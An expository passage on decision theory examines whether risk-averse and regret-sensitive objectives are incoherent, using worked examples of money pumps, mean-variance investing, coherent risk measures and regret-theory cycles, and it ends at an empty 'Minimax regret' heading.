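# Risk-averse and regret-sensitive objectives when some acts are impossible

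## Risk aversion, regret and what makes an objective coherent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. Under its standard rule, expected utility maximisation, the agent assigns a number to how much it wants each possible result, weights that number by the result's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. People often seem to have other objectives. An investor will accept a lower average return for a steadier one, and a gambler will turn down a good bet because they would regret losing it after refusing a certain win. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved theorems from which many theorists conclude that objectives like these are incoherent. But the proofs require the agent to rank a very large set of options, including some that nobody could carry out, and it is not obvious how much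 the conclusion depends on those.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A trader must decide on Friday how to use her market stall on Saturday. She can stock ice cream, which will make a profit of £100 if the day is dry and nothing if it is wet, or rent the stall to someone else for £36 whatever the weather. She thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely.

| Act | Dry (probability ½) | Wet (probability ½) |
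|---|---|---|
| Sell ice cream | £100 | £0 |
| Let the pitch | £36 | £36 |

The columns are states, ways the world may be that the trader does not control. The cells hold outcomes, the things she ends up with. Each row is an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes Savage's acts as functions from states to outcomes, so any way of filling in a row counts as an act, whether or not the trader could bring it about.

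Write p(s) for the probability of a state s, A(s) for the outcome of act A in that state, and u for utility, the number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of the act is then

EU(A) = p(s₁)·u(A(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(A(s₂)) + …

with one term for each state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works the sum for someone wondering whether to spend a year on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. A good year afloat has utility 200, a year with storm damage 20, and staying at home 100. Going to sea comes to 110, so she should go.

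Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries instead of acts. A lottery lists outcomes and their probabilities but leaves out the states, so "£100 if dry" and "£100 if wet" are the same lottery if dry and wet weather are equally likely.

### Where the aversion to risk can sit

If the trader's utility is the number of pounds, ice cream scores 50 and letting the pitch scores 36. Many sensible people would let the pitch anyway, and their reason can enter the calculation in at least three places.

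One is the utility function. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is the square root of its value in pounds. Selling ice cream then has an expected utility of ½·10 + ½·0 = 5, and letting the pitch has a utility of 6. The function is concave, meaning that it flattens as the sums grow, so the first £36 adds six units of utility and the next £64 adds only four. A trader with this utility function would accept a sure £25 in place of the ice cream, which earns £50 on average. Her preference is consistent with expected utility theory and needs no defence.

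Expected utility theory explains risk aversion only as extra units being worth less, and this does not fit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin-flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but will not give up a guaranteed cup without a very good upside. An expected utility maximiser can have only the first drinker's kind of reason.

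There is also a problem of scale, which the economist Matthew Rabin made exact in 2000. If someone who maximises expected utility turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. With a concave utility curve, her refusals imply that the utility of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with every further $210 of wealth. At that rate, the total utility she can gain is finite, however large the prize.

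Risk aversion can also lie in the rule that combines the utilities. Suppose the trader values pounds at face value but scores each act by its mean minus half its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Both ice cream results lie £50 from the mean of £50, so the standard deviation is 50 and the score is 50 − 25 = 25. Letting the pitch has no spread, so it still scores 36. She values the ice cream at £25, as does the trader with the square-root curve, so this one decision can't distinguish them. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed a rule of this family in 1953, adding to expected utility a term that depends on the gamble's standard deviation and skewness. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule also changes how utilities are combined, by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes.

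The remaining place is inside the outcomes. Suppose the trader values pounds at face value and takes plain averages, but going home with nothing bothers her more if she has refused a sure £36. If the regret is as bad as losing a further r pounds, ice cream scores ½·100 − ½·r, and she lets the pitch once r is above 28. (This ignores any regret over the £64 she misses by letting the pitch on a dry day.) She still uses the standard formula, but has divided "nothing" into "nothing" and "nothing, with regret", a move known as redescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worries that with enough redescription the theory forbids nothing, and that the agent ends up needing preferences over impossible objects.

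### The axioms, and what breaking them costs

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, calls preferences coherent when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He says he cannot define the word more exactly because different versions of the theory have different axioms. That seems right, since a charge of incoherence is only as strong as the case for the particular condition that the preferences violate. Four conditions matter most for risk and regret.

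Transitivity requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Statewise dominance requires preferring one act to another if it does better in some states and no worse in any. If one supplier's ice cream clears £101 on a dry day, another's clears £100, and both clear nothing on a wet day, the trader should prefer the first. Disliking risk gives her no reason to disagree. Gustafsson (2022) makes this point about a closely related principle in *Money-Pump Arguments*, noting that for every bad result of the better option, the worse option has an equally likely result that is even worse.

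The difficulty starts with the sure-thing principle. Savage illustrates it in *The sure-thing principle* (2012, a reprint) with a businessman thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. In the slightly different formal version, if two acts give the same outcome in some states, the preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

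Suppose there is also a chance of snow, which would close the market and leave the trader with nothing whichever act she had chosen. The probabilities are 0.4 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. Under the rule "mean minus half the standard deviation", ice cream scores about 15.5 and letting the pitch 21.6, so she lets the pitch. Now the council promises every stallholder £500 if it snows. Her two acts still give the same payoff as each other in snow, but the scores become about 47.3 for ice cream and 36.0 for letting the pitch, so she switches. The £500 gives the two acts almost the same standard deviation, so ice cream's higher mean decides the choice. With the square-root curve she could not have switched, because the promise adds the same amount, 0.2·√500, to both totals.

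Independence is the matching condition for lotteries: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, should not change their ranking. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second pair is the first pair played with probability two-thirds, with nothing won otherwise. Many people have such preferences, but maximizing expected utility cannot produce them, whatever the utility function for money.

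The usual argument against breaking such a rule is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's opening example is a job candidate in 1955 whose preferences form a cycle. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because of the salary. He is first offered the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. He ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

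A candidate who saw this coming might refuse to trade at all, which Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls the foresight response. Gustafsson replies by putting the fee first. The dean asks for a small payment to let the candidate keep his full professorship and receive no further offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the professorship for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that he would accept the assistant post at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. So he is now choosing between the full professorship less a small fee and the associate post. He pays, though he could have kept the professorship without paying by refusing all three times.

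A similar scheme works on someone whose preferences violate independence. She holds a ticket with a two-thirds chance of becoming a one-in-two chance of $3 million; otherwise she gets nothing. If the first stage goes well, someone will offer her $1 million for the ticket, and she knows she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a two-thirds chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the one-third chance of $3 million she would have if no offer were made. So she pays a fee beforehand to prevent the offer. She could have kept the same ticket for free by declining to pay the fee and then refusing the offer.

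Gustafsson lists the premises of these arguments that one can reject. The relevant one here is that the trades are possible. They need not be likely, since he thinks a person's rationality should not depend on the situations she happens to meet. But there is no money pump if some of the outcomes cannot occur in the required order, and he calls the assumption that they can a substantial one.

### The field, the menu and the achievable acts

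Expected utility theorists usually add a further axiom, completeness: the agent ranks every pair of acts. It looks harmless until one counts the acts.

In Savage's best-known example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. In the passage Richard Jeffrey quotes in *Savage's Omelet* (put online in 2022), the cook has to decide "among three acts only": to break the egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. These three acts are the menu, the acts available in one decision. With two states, egg good and egg rotten, they give six different outcomes. There are thirty-six ways to assign one of these outcomes to each state, and Savage's theorem treats each way as an act and requires the cook to rank them all. This larger collection is the field of preference, and it includes impossible acts, such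 as one that yields a fine six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten.

The achievable acts, a set between the menu and the field, are those the agent could carry out in some situation it might face. For example, an act that pays nothing on a dry day and £100 on a wet one is not on the trader's menu this Saturday, but she would earn roughly that from a stock of umbrellas. When outcomes are sums of money, the achievable acts cover much of the field, because a willing bookmaker can attach almost any sum to almost any state.

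The rectangular field assumption, as Broome calls it, requires the field of acts to contain every function from states to outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, the field includes an act that gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. This is a constant act, one with the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that Savage relied on having such an act for every outcome without including the assumption among his postulates. Broome's example has a different problem. The theory may require a gamble in which fine weather tomorrow is the prize if a coin lands heads. That description isn't contradictory, but a coin toss cannot determine the weather.

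Describing outcomes in finer detail makes the problem of impossible acts worse. A sum of money can be the outcome of an act in any state, but "nothing, after refusing a sure £36" can't, because it includes information about what else was on offer. So an agent who counts regret as part of her outcomes to satisfy the sure-thing principle may thereby fill the field of acts with ones she could never perform.

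When someone claims that an objective violates an axiom, it matters which of these sets the acts in the proof come from. If they are all on one menu, the agent may pick a dominated act from it, and the loss is observable. The trader who switched when the council made its promise never had all four acts on offer together, but each pair could be on offer some Saturday. She could therefore actually make the reversal, so her objective can't be defended on the grounds that the acts are impossible. If one of the acts belongs only to the field, no decision would ever reveal the conflict and no dean could arrange the trades, so the critic has to argue that the agent should have ranked that act anyway.

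## An investor who penalises variance or tail losses

In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed that an investor should judge a portfolio by two numbers: its mean return and its variance, the average squared distance of the return from the mean. In the simplest version she scores each act A by

V(A) = E[A] − λ·Var[A]

where the positive number λ sets how much mean she will give up to be rid of one unit of variance. Money counts at face value, so her aversion to risk sits in the rule that combines the outcomes, as it did for the market trader who subtracted half the standard deviation. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, call this the most influential theory in the practice of investment. Firms use it to decide whether to build factories, and funds use it to decide which shares to hold. Many expected utility theorists nevertheless regard it as incoherent, and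 part of their case needs nothing stranger than a raffle ticket.

### A ticket that cannot lose

Suppose λ is 0.2 and someone offers the investor a free ticket that pays £10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The mean is £1 and the variance is 0.1·10² − 1² = 9, so the ticket scores 1 − 0.2·9 = −0.8. Having no ticket scores 0. She therefore prefers having no ticket to having one that cannot lose her money, which violates statewise dominance.

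The mean grows in proportion to the prize, but the variance grows with its square. A ticket paying x with probability p scores px − λp(1 − p)x². With the numbers above, the score rises until the prize reaches about £2.78, then falls, and is negative for any prize above £5.56. The investor would accept the ticket if it paid only £5. A smaller λ raises the threshold, but for any positive λ she still refuses the ticket if the prize is large enough. Penalising the standard deviation instead doesn't help. The trader who uses "mean minus half the standard deviation" turns down every free ticket with less than a one-in-five chance of winning, whatever the prize.

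The same fault can distort an ordinary portfolio. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, consider an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset, which returns what she puts in, and a risky one with five possible returns per pound invested, from 0.97 to 1.05. With λ = 5, she borrows to hold 2.08 times her wealth in the risky asset. They then raise only the best return, which has a probability of 0.1.

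| Best return per pound | Share of wealth in the risky asset |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 |
| 1.20 | 0.675 |
| 1.50 | 0.247 |
| 3.00 | 0.057 |

Some reduction in her holding is reasonable, because she can give up part of the new gain in the best state to be safer in the bad ones. But her holding keeps shrinking towards zero as the asset improves. When the best return is 3.00, the asset earns 20.5 per cent on average and never loses more than 3 per cent, yet she puts less than 6 per cent of her wealth into it.

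### Borch's argument

The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch thought the fault was quite general. Borch (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves*, argued that nobody can rank investments sensibly by mean and standard deviation alone, whatever the formula that trades one against the other. As Johnstone and Lindley set out the proof, it starts with an investor who is indifferent between any investment with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and any investment with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, where both the means and the standard deviations differ. Borch constructs two tickets with exactly these values. Each pays x with probability 1 − p, and with probability p they pay y₁ and y₂ respectively, where

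x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂), and y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂).

The tickets have the same chance of winning and pay the same when they lose. Since y₁ and y₂ always differ, one ticket is better, but the investor must be indifferent between them.

In Johnstone and Lindley's illustration, tickets A and B have means of 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 15 and 25. Ticket A then pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. An investor with λ = 0.025 scores both at 4.375.

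Borch concluded that mean-variance indifference curves cannot exist, and said he would go on teaching the method but warn his students against applying it. Johnstone and Lindley think his conclusion goes too far, and they seem to be right. The proof shows that an investor cannot sensibly be indifferent between *all* pairs of investments with the given means and standard deviations, but two other investments with the same means and standard deviations might well be equally good. The argument therefore depends on which acts the investor has to rank, although the tickets it uses are possible, since anyone with a coin and enough cash could issue them.

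The economist David Baron replied in 1977 by restricting the payoffs. An expected utility maximiser with the quadratic utility function u(x) = 2ax − x² ranks investments by mean and variance alone, because her expected utility is 2aμ − μ² − σ². But the function rises only until x = a, after which more money makes her worse off. To be indifferent between tickets A and B she must assign the same utility to 25 and 45, so her a is 35 and the prize of 45 lies in the range where utility is falling. If no investment can pay more than 35, ticket B is not among the acts and Borch's example cannot arise. Johnstone and Lindley add that the restriction has to apply to each possible payoff. Excluding only investments whose mean exceeds a would not rule out ticket B, which has a mean of 20.

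Baron's reply does not rescue Markowitz's linear score, which lacks the −μ² term. If someone tosses a coin to decide which of the two tickets the investor gets, the mean is 15 and the variance is 450, because the variance of a mixture includes an extra amount for the distance between the two means. The score is 15 − 0.025·450 = 3.75. She is indifferent between A and B but would rather have either than let a coin choose, and independence forbids that. Johnstone and Lindley show that an investor who ranks by mean and standard deviation, and who doesn't mind such coin tosses, must have indifference curves that are arcs of circles, exactly the curves that quadratic utility produces. Even then she cannot rank every combination of mean and standard deviation consistently, so some of them have to be left out. (The coin-toss preference returns later as a violation of the averaging axiom, in Richard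 Jeffrey's theory.)

### When returns are normal

Fund managers rarely choose between raffle tickets, so we should also ask how much of the problem remains when every available portfolio has a normal, bell-shaped distribution of returns.

Take an investor who maximises expected utility with the exponential function u(x) = −e^(−κx), where κ is positive. The function always increases with money and is concave. Write the return as X = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density proportional to e^(−z²/2). To find the expected value of e^(−κσZ), combine the exponents and complete the square:

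−κσz − z²/2 = −(z + κσ)²/2 + κ²σ²/2.

The first term on the right describes another bell curve of the same shape, moved to the left, which still has a total area of one. Only the constant factor e^(κ²σ²/2) remains. Therefore

E[u(X)] = −e^(−κμ)·e^(κ²σ²/2) = −exp[−κ(μ − (κ/2)σ²)].

This increases with μ − (κ/2)σ², which is Markowitz's score with λ = κ/2. So if every portfolio's return is normally distributed, an investor with λ = 0.2 ranks portfolios exactly as an expected utility maximiser with κ = 0.4 does.

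The investor never prefers a dominated portfolio to the one that dominates it if their returns are jointly normal, meaning that every linear combination of them is normal too. If one portfolio never pays less than another, the difference between their returns must be constant, because a normal variable with any variance is sometimes negative. The two portfolios then have the same variance, so the investor chooses the one with the higher mean.

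An observer could not tell the two investors apart by their choices among normal portfolios, but they disagree about the free £10 ticket. The ticket raises the exponential investor's expected utility from −1 to about −0.902, so it is worth about 26 pence to her. The Markowitz investor scores the ticket at −0.8, compared with 0 for having no ticket, and so would refuse it.

The result extends beyond normal returns in a weaker form. Johnstone and Lindley point out that the returns need only have distributions of the same shape, differing in centre and scale. Expected utility then depends only on those two quantities, and so on the mean and standard deviation if these exist. Because investors combine assets, the combinations must also have that shape. They do for the elliptical distributions, which include the normal and some fatter-tailed distributions such as the multivariate Student's t.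 In 1983 the economist Gary Chamberlain characterised the distributions that imply mean-variance utility.

In these wider families the price of variance need not be constant, and the investor is not free to invent it. Textbooks often draw whatever mean-variance indifference curves look plausible. John Chipman proved in 1973 that for normal returns, and for a utility function that doesn't grow too fast, a score V(σ, μ) is the expected value of some utility function only if

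(1/σ)·∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂μ².

A fixed penalty for each unit of standard deviation fails this test, and no rescaling of the score fixes this. So the trader's rule is not an expected utility ranking even when every act's payoff is normally distributed, although it respects dominance in that case.

Johnstone and Lindley object to restricting returns to normal distributions at all. If a coin decides which of two normal portfolios the investor gets, the resulting return is generally not normal. They call it self-defeating to assume such gambles away when anyone can create them.

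Chipman and Baron's defence assumes that the investor can divide her money between the two portfolios in any proportion. If she is risk-averse and maximises expected utility, she will always prefer splitting it equally to tossing a coin between the two, because splitting smooths her returns. She can then ignore randomised assets, and combinations of jointly normal assets are still normal.

That shows she would not seek out coin tosses, but she may face them anyway. Baron himself noted that a company's cash flow may follow one distribution if it wins a lawsuit and another if it loses. Johnstone and Lindley mention a commercially successful "mystery bet", in which the buyer receives a randomly chosen bet on a randomly chosen race. If the alternative is worse and she cannot divide her money, she has to rank the randomised asset.

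### Value at risk and the average of the worst cases

Variance counts unexpectedly good results as risk, so banks and their regulators often look only at losses. Value at risk at the 95 per cent level is the smallest sum that the loss has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Conditional value at risk at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

Suppose a bank makes a loan on which it loses £100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. The value at risk at the 5 per cent level is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5 per cent. It would still be zero if the possible loss were £1 million. The conditional value at risk for the original loan is £80, because the bank loses £100 in four-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases.

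If the bank makes two such loans to borrowers who default independently, the chance of at least one default is 7.84 per cent. The value at risk of the pair is therefore £100, though that of each loan alone is zero. By this measure, a bank could appear to eliminate its risk by moving each loan into a separate subsidiary. The conditional value at risk of the pair is about £103, less than the £160 total for the two loans measured separately.

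In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions that a reasonable risk measure should meet, and called a measure coherent if it meets all four. Below, X and Y are the payoffs of two positions and ρ is the risk measure.

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain sum k lowers the risk by k, so ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k.
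- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so that combining two positions never creates extra risk.

Value at risk meets every condition except subadditivity, as the two loans show. Conditional value at risk meets all four. Markowitz's score with its sign reversed fails monotonicity, as the free ticket shows. It also fails positive homogeneity, because doubling a position quadruples its variance.

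An investor who dislikes spread can meet the conditions by penalising only losses above the expected loss. *Risk Minimization, Regret Minimization and Progressive Hedging Algorithms* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2019) discusses a coherent measure that adds to the expected loss a multiple, at most one, of the root mean square of the losses in excess of that expectation. With a multiple of one, the £10 ticket has a risk of −1 + √0.9, or about −0.05. This is lower than the zero risk of having no ticket, so the investor accepts it.

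### Why a coherent measure can still break independence

An investor whose risk measure is "coherent" in this technical sense can still violate the axioms of expected utility theory. The market trader's stall shows this. Suppose she values each act by its average result in the worst 80 per cent of cases. This is conditional value at risk with the sign reversed, though a bank would use a much smaller share.

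If the day can only be dry or wet, and each is equally likely, the worst 80 per cent of cases for ice cream are all the wet days, when she makes nothing, and three-fifths of the dry days, when she makes £100. Her average over those cases is £37.50, which is more than the £36 she would get from letting the pitch, so she sells ice cream. The next case adds a 20 per cent chance of snow, when she gets nothing either way.

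| Result if it snows | Value of ice cream | Value of letting the pitch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £25 | £27 | Let the pitch |
| £500 | £50 | £36 | Sell ice cream |

Mixing each act with the same chance of nothing reverses her preference, so she violates independence. Her preferences in the two rows of the table also violate the sure-thing principle, because the rows differ only in the result that both acts give if it snows. As before, she could face each of these choices on some Saturday.

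A result that Sun and colleagues recount helps explain why. Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. When the measure is the average loss over the worst 80 per cent of cases, the set contains every distribution that raises no state's probability by more than a quarter. In effect, the trader evaluates each act using the distribution in this set that is worst for it. For both acts, the probability of snow rises from 0.2 to 0.25 if snow brings nothing and falls to zero if it brings £500. In expected utility theory, an outcome shared by two acts cancels out because the theory uses the same probabilities for every act. Here it doesn't cancel, because it helps determine the weights on the other outcomes. The four conditions allow this because they cover adding payoffs state by state but not mixing lotteries.

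The economist Faruk Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion is another example. It defines the value v of an act as the point at which the expected amount by which the act's utility exceeds v equals 1 + β times the expected amount by which it falls short. The number β measures aversion to disappointment. If the trader counts pounds at face value and her β is 1, selling ice cream on a dry-or-wet day is worth £33.33 to her, so she lets the pitch. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) shows that v is an expectile, a statistic that finance researchers already used as a coherent measure of risk. Gul had weakened the independence axiom to accommodate choices like those Allais described, so the same formula can satisfy Artzner and colleagues' conditions while violating one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

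Coherent measures also guarantee only that an investor will never strictly prefer a dominated act; she may still be indifferent between it and the better one. Suppose four states are equally likely, and one act pays 1, 2, 3 and 4 in them while another pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. An investor who looks only at the worst half of cases values both at 1.5, so she might pick the worse act. Adding a small weight on the overall mean would break the tie in favour of the better act.

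### The monotone repair

Maccheroni and colleagues use the same two acts to show that a Markowitz investor with λ = 1 strictly prefers the worse one. They propose changing her objective as little as possible, starting from the set of acts on which it behaves well. An act belongs to this set if none of its payoffs exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.2 the limit is £2.50, so the free ticket is outside the set because its prize is £9 above its mean.

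The investor keeps her old score for acts within the set. For any other act, she reduces every payoff above a cap to that cap, using the highest cap that brings the act inside the set, and scores the result. This lowers the ticket's prize to £2.78 and raises its score from −0.8 to about 0.14, so she accepts it. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that, among objectives that are monotone and agree with Markowitz's on the set, no other gives any act a lower score or stays closer to the original.

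The repaired score is also the best score the original investor could reach by throwing money away. If she could promise to hand back £7.22 of the £10 prize, she would score the ticket at 0.14 without any repair. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone*, works out when an investor trading over time can do something like this by setting aside money at no cost and improving the mean-variance efficiency of what remains.

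In the portfolio example, the repaired investor reduces her holding of the risky asset from 2.083 to 1.838 times her wealth when the best return rises to 1.10, and then holds it there however much further the return rises. This is more sensible than selling nearly everything, but it means she ignores the further gains altogether. A free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £1 million also scores 0.14, the same as the £10 ticket. She no longer prefers less money to more, but she can be indifferent between them, so strict statewise dominance still fails. The repair does not restore independence either, because she uses the original score on the good set, where she still penalises coin tosses between investments with different means.

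### Adding an option to the menu

A variance penalty can therefore be harmless for every act available to the investor. But this defence can fail if the set of achievable acts grows, and people in finance expand that set as part of their work.

Suppose her available portfolios all have jointly normal returns, so that with λ = 0.2 she behaves exactly like the exponential investor. One share has a normally distributed annual gain with a mean of £1 and a standard deviation of £10. A broker offers her a free call option that pays the amount by which the gain exceeds £11, or nothing if it doesn't. The option has a mean payoff of £0.83 and a variance of 6.84, so it scores 0.83 − 0.2·6.84, or about −0.53. If she must take all of the option or none, she declines it. If she may take part of it, she takes about 30 per cent. The exponential investor takes all of it. The two now behave differently because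 the option's payoff is not normally distributed, although the share's gain still is.

It would be a mistake to infer that a richer market always makes matters worse. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* treats an investor who can trade continuously in a market where prices also depend on a factor that nobody can trade. Every strategy that is optimal under Markowitz's objective is optimal under the monotone version there, and the reverse holds too. The Markowitz investor in that market still ranks some free tickets below nothing, but the flaw does not affect what she buys, because something she likes better is always available. She is in more danger with a short menu, such as one free option and the chance to decline it. (Over several periods a variance penalty can also lead her to abandon her own plan, a difficulty that artificial agents share.)

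## Choosers who compare with what they gave up

The mean-variance investor scores each act by its own payoffs. A regret-sensitive agent also compares those payoffs with what the other acts would have paid, so her evaluation of an act can depend on the acts she turned down. Economists have built this comparison into theories of choice in several ways, and the theories differ in which standard axiom they drop.

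### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people compare two acts state by state. The agent prefers A to B when the sum

p(s₁)·Q(u(A(s₁)) − u(B(s₁))) + p(s₂)·Q(u(A(s₂)) − u(B(s₂))) + …

is greater than zero. Q is an increasing function that gives each difference in utility its weight in the decision. Exchanging the two acts must reverse the sign of the sum, so Q(−x) = −Q(x). If Q is a straight line, the sum is proportional to the difference between the two expected utilities and the theory adds nothing new. Regret theory takes Q to be convex for gains, meaning that it gets steeper, so one difference of 2 counts for more than two differences of 1. The examples below use Q(x) = x² for gains and −x² for losses.

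Regret sensitivity differs from risk aversion in that it can lead an agent both to gamble and to insure. Suppose the agent's utility is linear in money and she can pay £10 for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £100. If she buys it, she is £90 better off than a non-buyer when it wins and £10 worse off when it loses. Squaring these differences, keeping their signs, and weighting them by probability gives 0.1·8,100 − 0.9·100 = 720, so she buys. Now suppose £10 would insure her against a one-in-ten chance of losing £100. The differences and probabilities are the same, so she buys the insurance too. In both cases she is avoiding the large regret of having missed £90. An agent with a concave utility function and no regret would insure but refuse the ticket.

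The market trader who would regret going home with nothing let her pitch, but that calculation left out the £64 she would miss on a dry day. Regret theory includes both comparisons, and since she would miss only £36 on a wet day, she sells ice cream. (With two equally likely states the larger difference always wins, whatever the shape of Q.)

Comparing two acts in this way respects statewise dominance, because no term of the sum can be negative if A is at least as good as B in every state. It also respects the sure-thing principle, because a state in which both acts pay the same adds Q(0) = 0 to the sum. The council's promise of £500 if it snows therefore can't make the regretful trader switch, although it did make the trader who penalised standard deviation switch.

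She can still violate independence, because a lottery does not specify which of its prizes coincide with which prizes of the alternative. Take Gustafsson's million-dollar lotteries, and let nothing, $1 million and $3 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8. She first chooses between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $3 million. The sum is ½·1² − ½·0.8² = 0.18 in favour of the sure million. She then chooses between a ticket with a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the organisers draw the two tickets separately, the $3 million ticket wins alone with probability 1/9, both win with probability 2/9, and the $1 million ticket wins alone with probability 4/9. The sum is (1/9)·1.8² + (2/9)·0.8² − (4/9)·1² ≈ 0.06 in favour of the $3 million ticket. If a single draw settled both tickets, so that the $3 million ticket won only when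 the $1 million ticket did, she would choose the $1 million ticket and would not violate independence.

The preference for the long shot depends on Q(1.8) being larger than Q(1) + Q(0.8). This property is called super-additivity. In *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) prove that for independent lotteries, a regret rule can produce the related pattern Allais described only if Q is super-additive somewhere.

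### A cycle among three tickets

Regret theory drops the axiom of transitivity even when the states are fixed. Suppose a dealer sells three tickets on one roll of a fair die.

| Ticket | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 | £2 | £3 |
| B | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| C | £3 | £1 | £2 |

Ticket A pays £1 less than B in the first two columns and £2 more in the third. Q(2) = 4 is greater than 2·Q(1) = 2, so the agent prefers A to B. Ticket B pays £2 more than C in the middle column and £1 less in the others, so she prefers B to C. By the same reasoning, she prefers C to A. Any Q that is strictly convex for gains produces this cycle. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent among the tickets, since each gives a one-in-three chance each of £1, £2 and £3.

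The dealer can use the cycle as a money pump. The agent would pay up to about 24 pence to exchange any ticket for the one she prefers to it, so he charges 20 for each exchange. Starting with B, she pays for A, then for C, then for B again, and has spent 60 pence to end up with the ticket she started with. The whole scheme is possible, since the dealer needs only a die and a few pounds, and each pair of tickets could be a real menu. A regret theorist therefore can't dismiss the cycle as a product of acts that belong only to the field of preference.

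Loomes and Sugden defended the cycle in 1982 by rejecting the demand for transitivity. They argued that if people feel regret, it is not irrational for them to take it into account. Having A after refusing B is a different experience from having A after refusing C, so choices between pairs need not fit a single ranking of A, B and C.

This also leaves open what she does when she can have any of the three tickets. By symmetry, a rule that depends only on payoffs and probabilities must rank them equally. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two acts. They showed that under the extended theory, someone with non-transitive pairwise preferences will not go round the cycle forever and cannot be money-pumped into bankruptcy. This does not guarantee that she never pays for something she could have had for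 free.

Gustafsson's version of the pump, where the fee comes first, tests the defence better. The agent holds ticket A. The dealer will offer to swap it for B and, if she refuses, for C. Before he makes any offers, she can pay him 20 pence to make none. If she considers only the tickets on offer at each moment, she is caught in the same way as the job candidate. She foresees that she would end up with B, so she pays 20 pence to keep a ticket she could have kept for free.

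She could avoid this by including in her regret every ticket she could have had at any stage. Her menu then contains A, B, C and "A less 20 pence" from the start. A dominates the last of these, so any sensible extension of the theory to larger menus will reject it. But her choices would then depend on lapsed offers, so after refusing B she would have to treat the choice between A and C differently from someone who was never offered B. I think this is less strange for regret than for most motives, because people do regret chances that have gone. Whether the pump works therefore depends less on which tickets the dealer can supply than on how long she keeps a refused ticket in the comparison.

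Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan identify a case in which the cycle cannot arise. If the lotteries are independent, the rule is transitive only when Q(x) is proportional to aˣ − a⁻ˣ for some number a above 1. With that function the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher ratio

E[aᵘ] / E[a⁻ᵘ],

where u is the utility of the prize. Each lottery then has a score of its own, which she can work out without knowing the alternative. But this Q is convex for gains, so if one roll of the die settles all three tickets, the cycle returns.

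### Minimax regret

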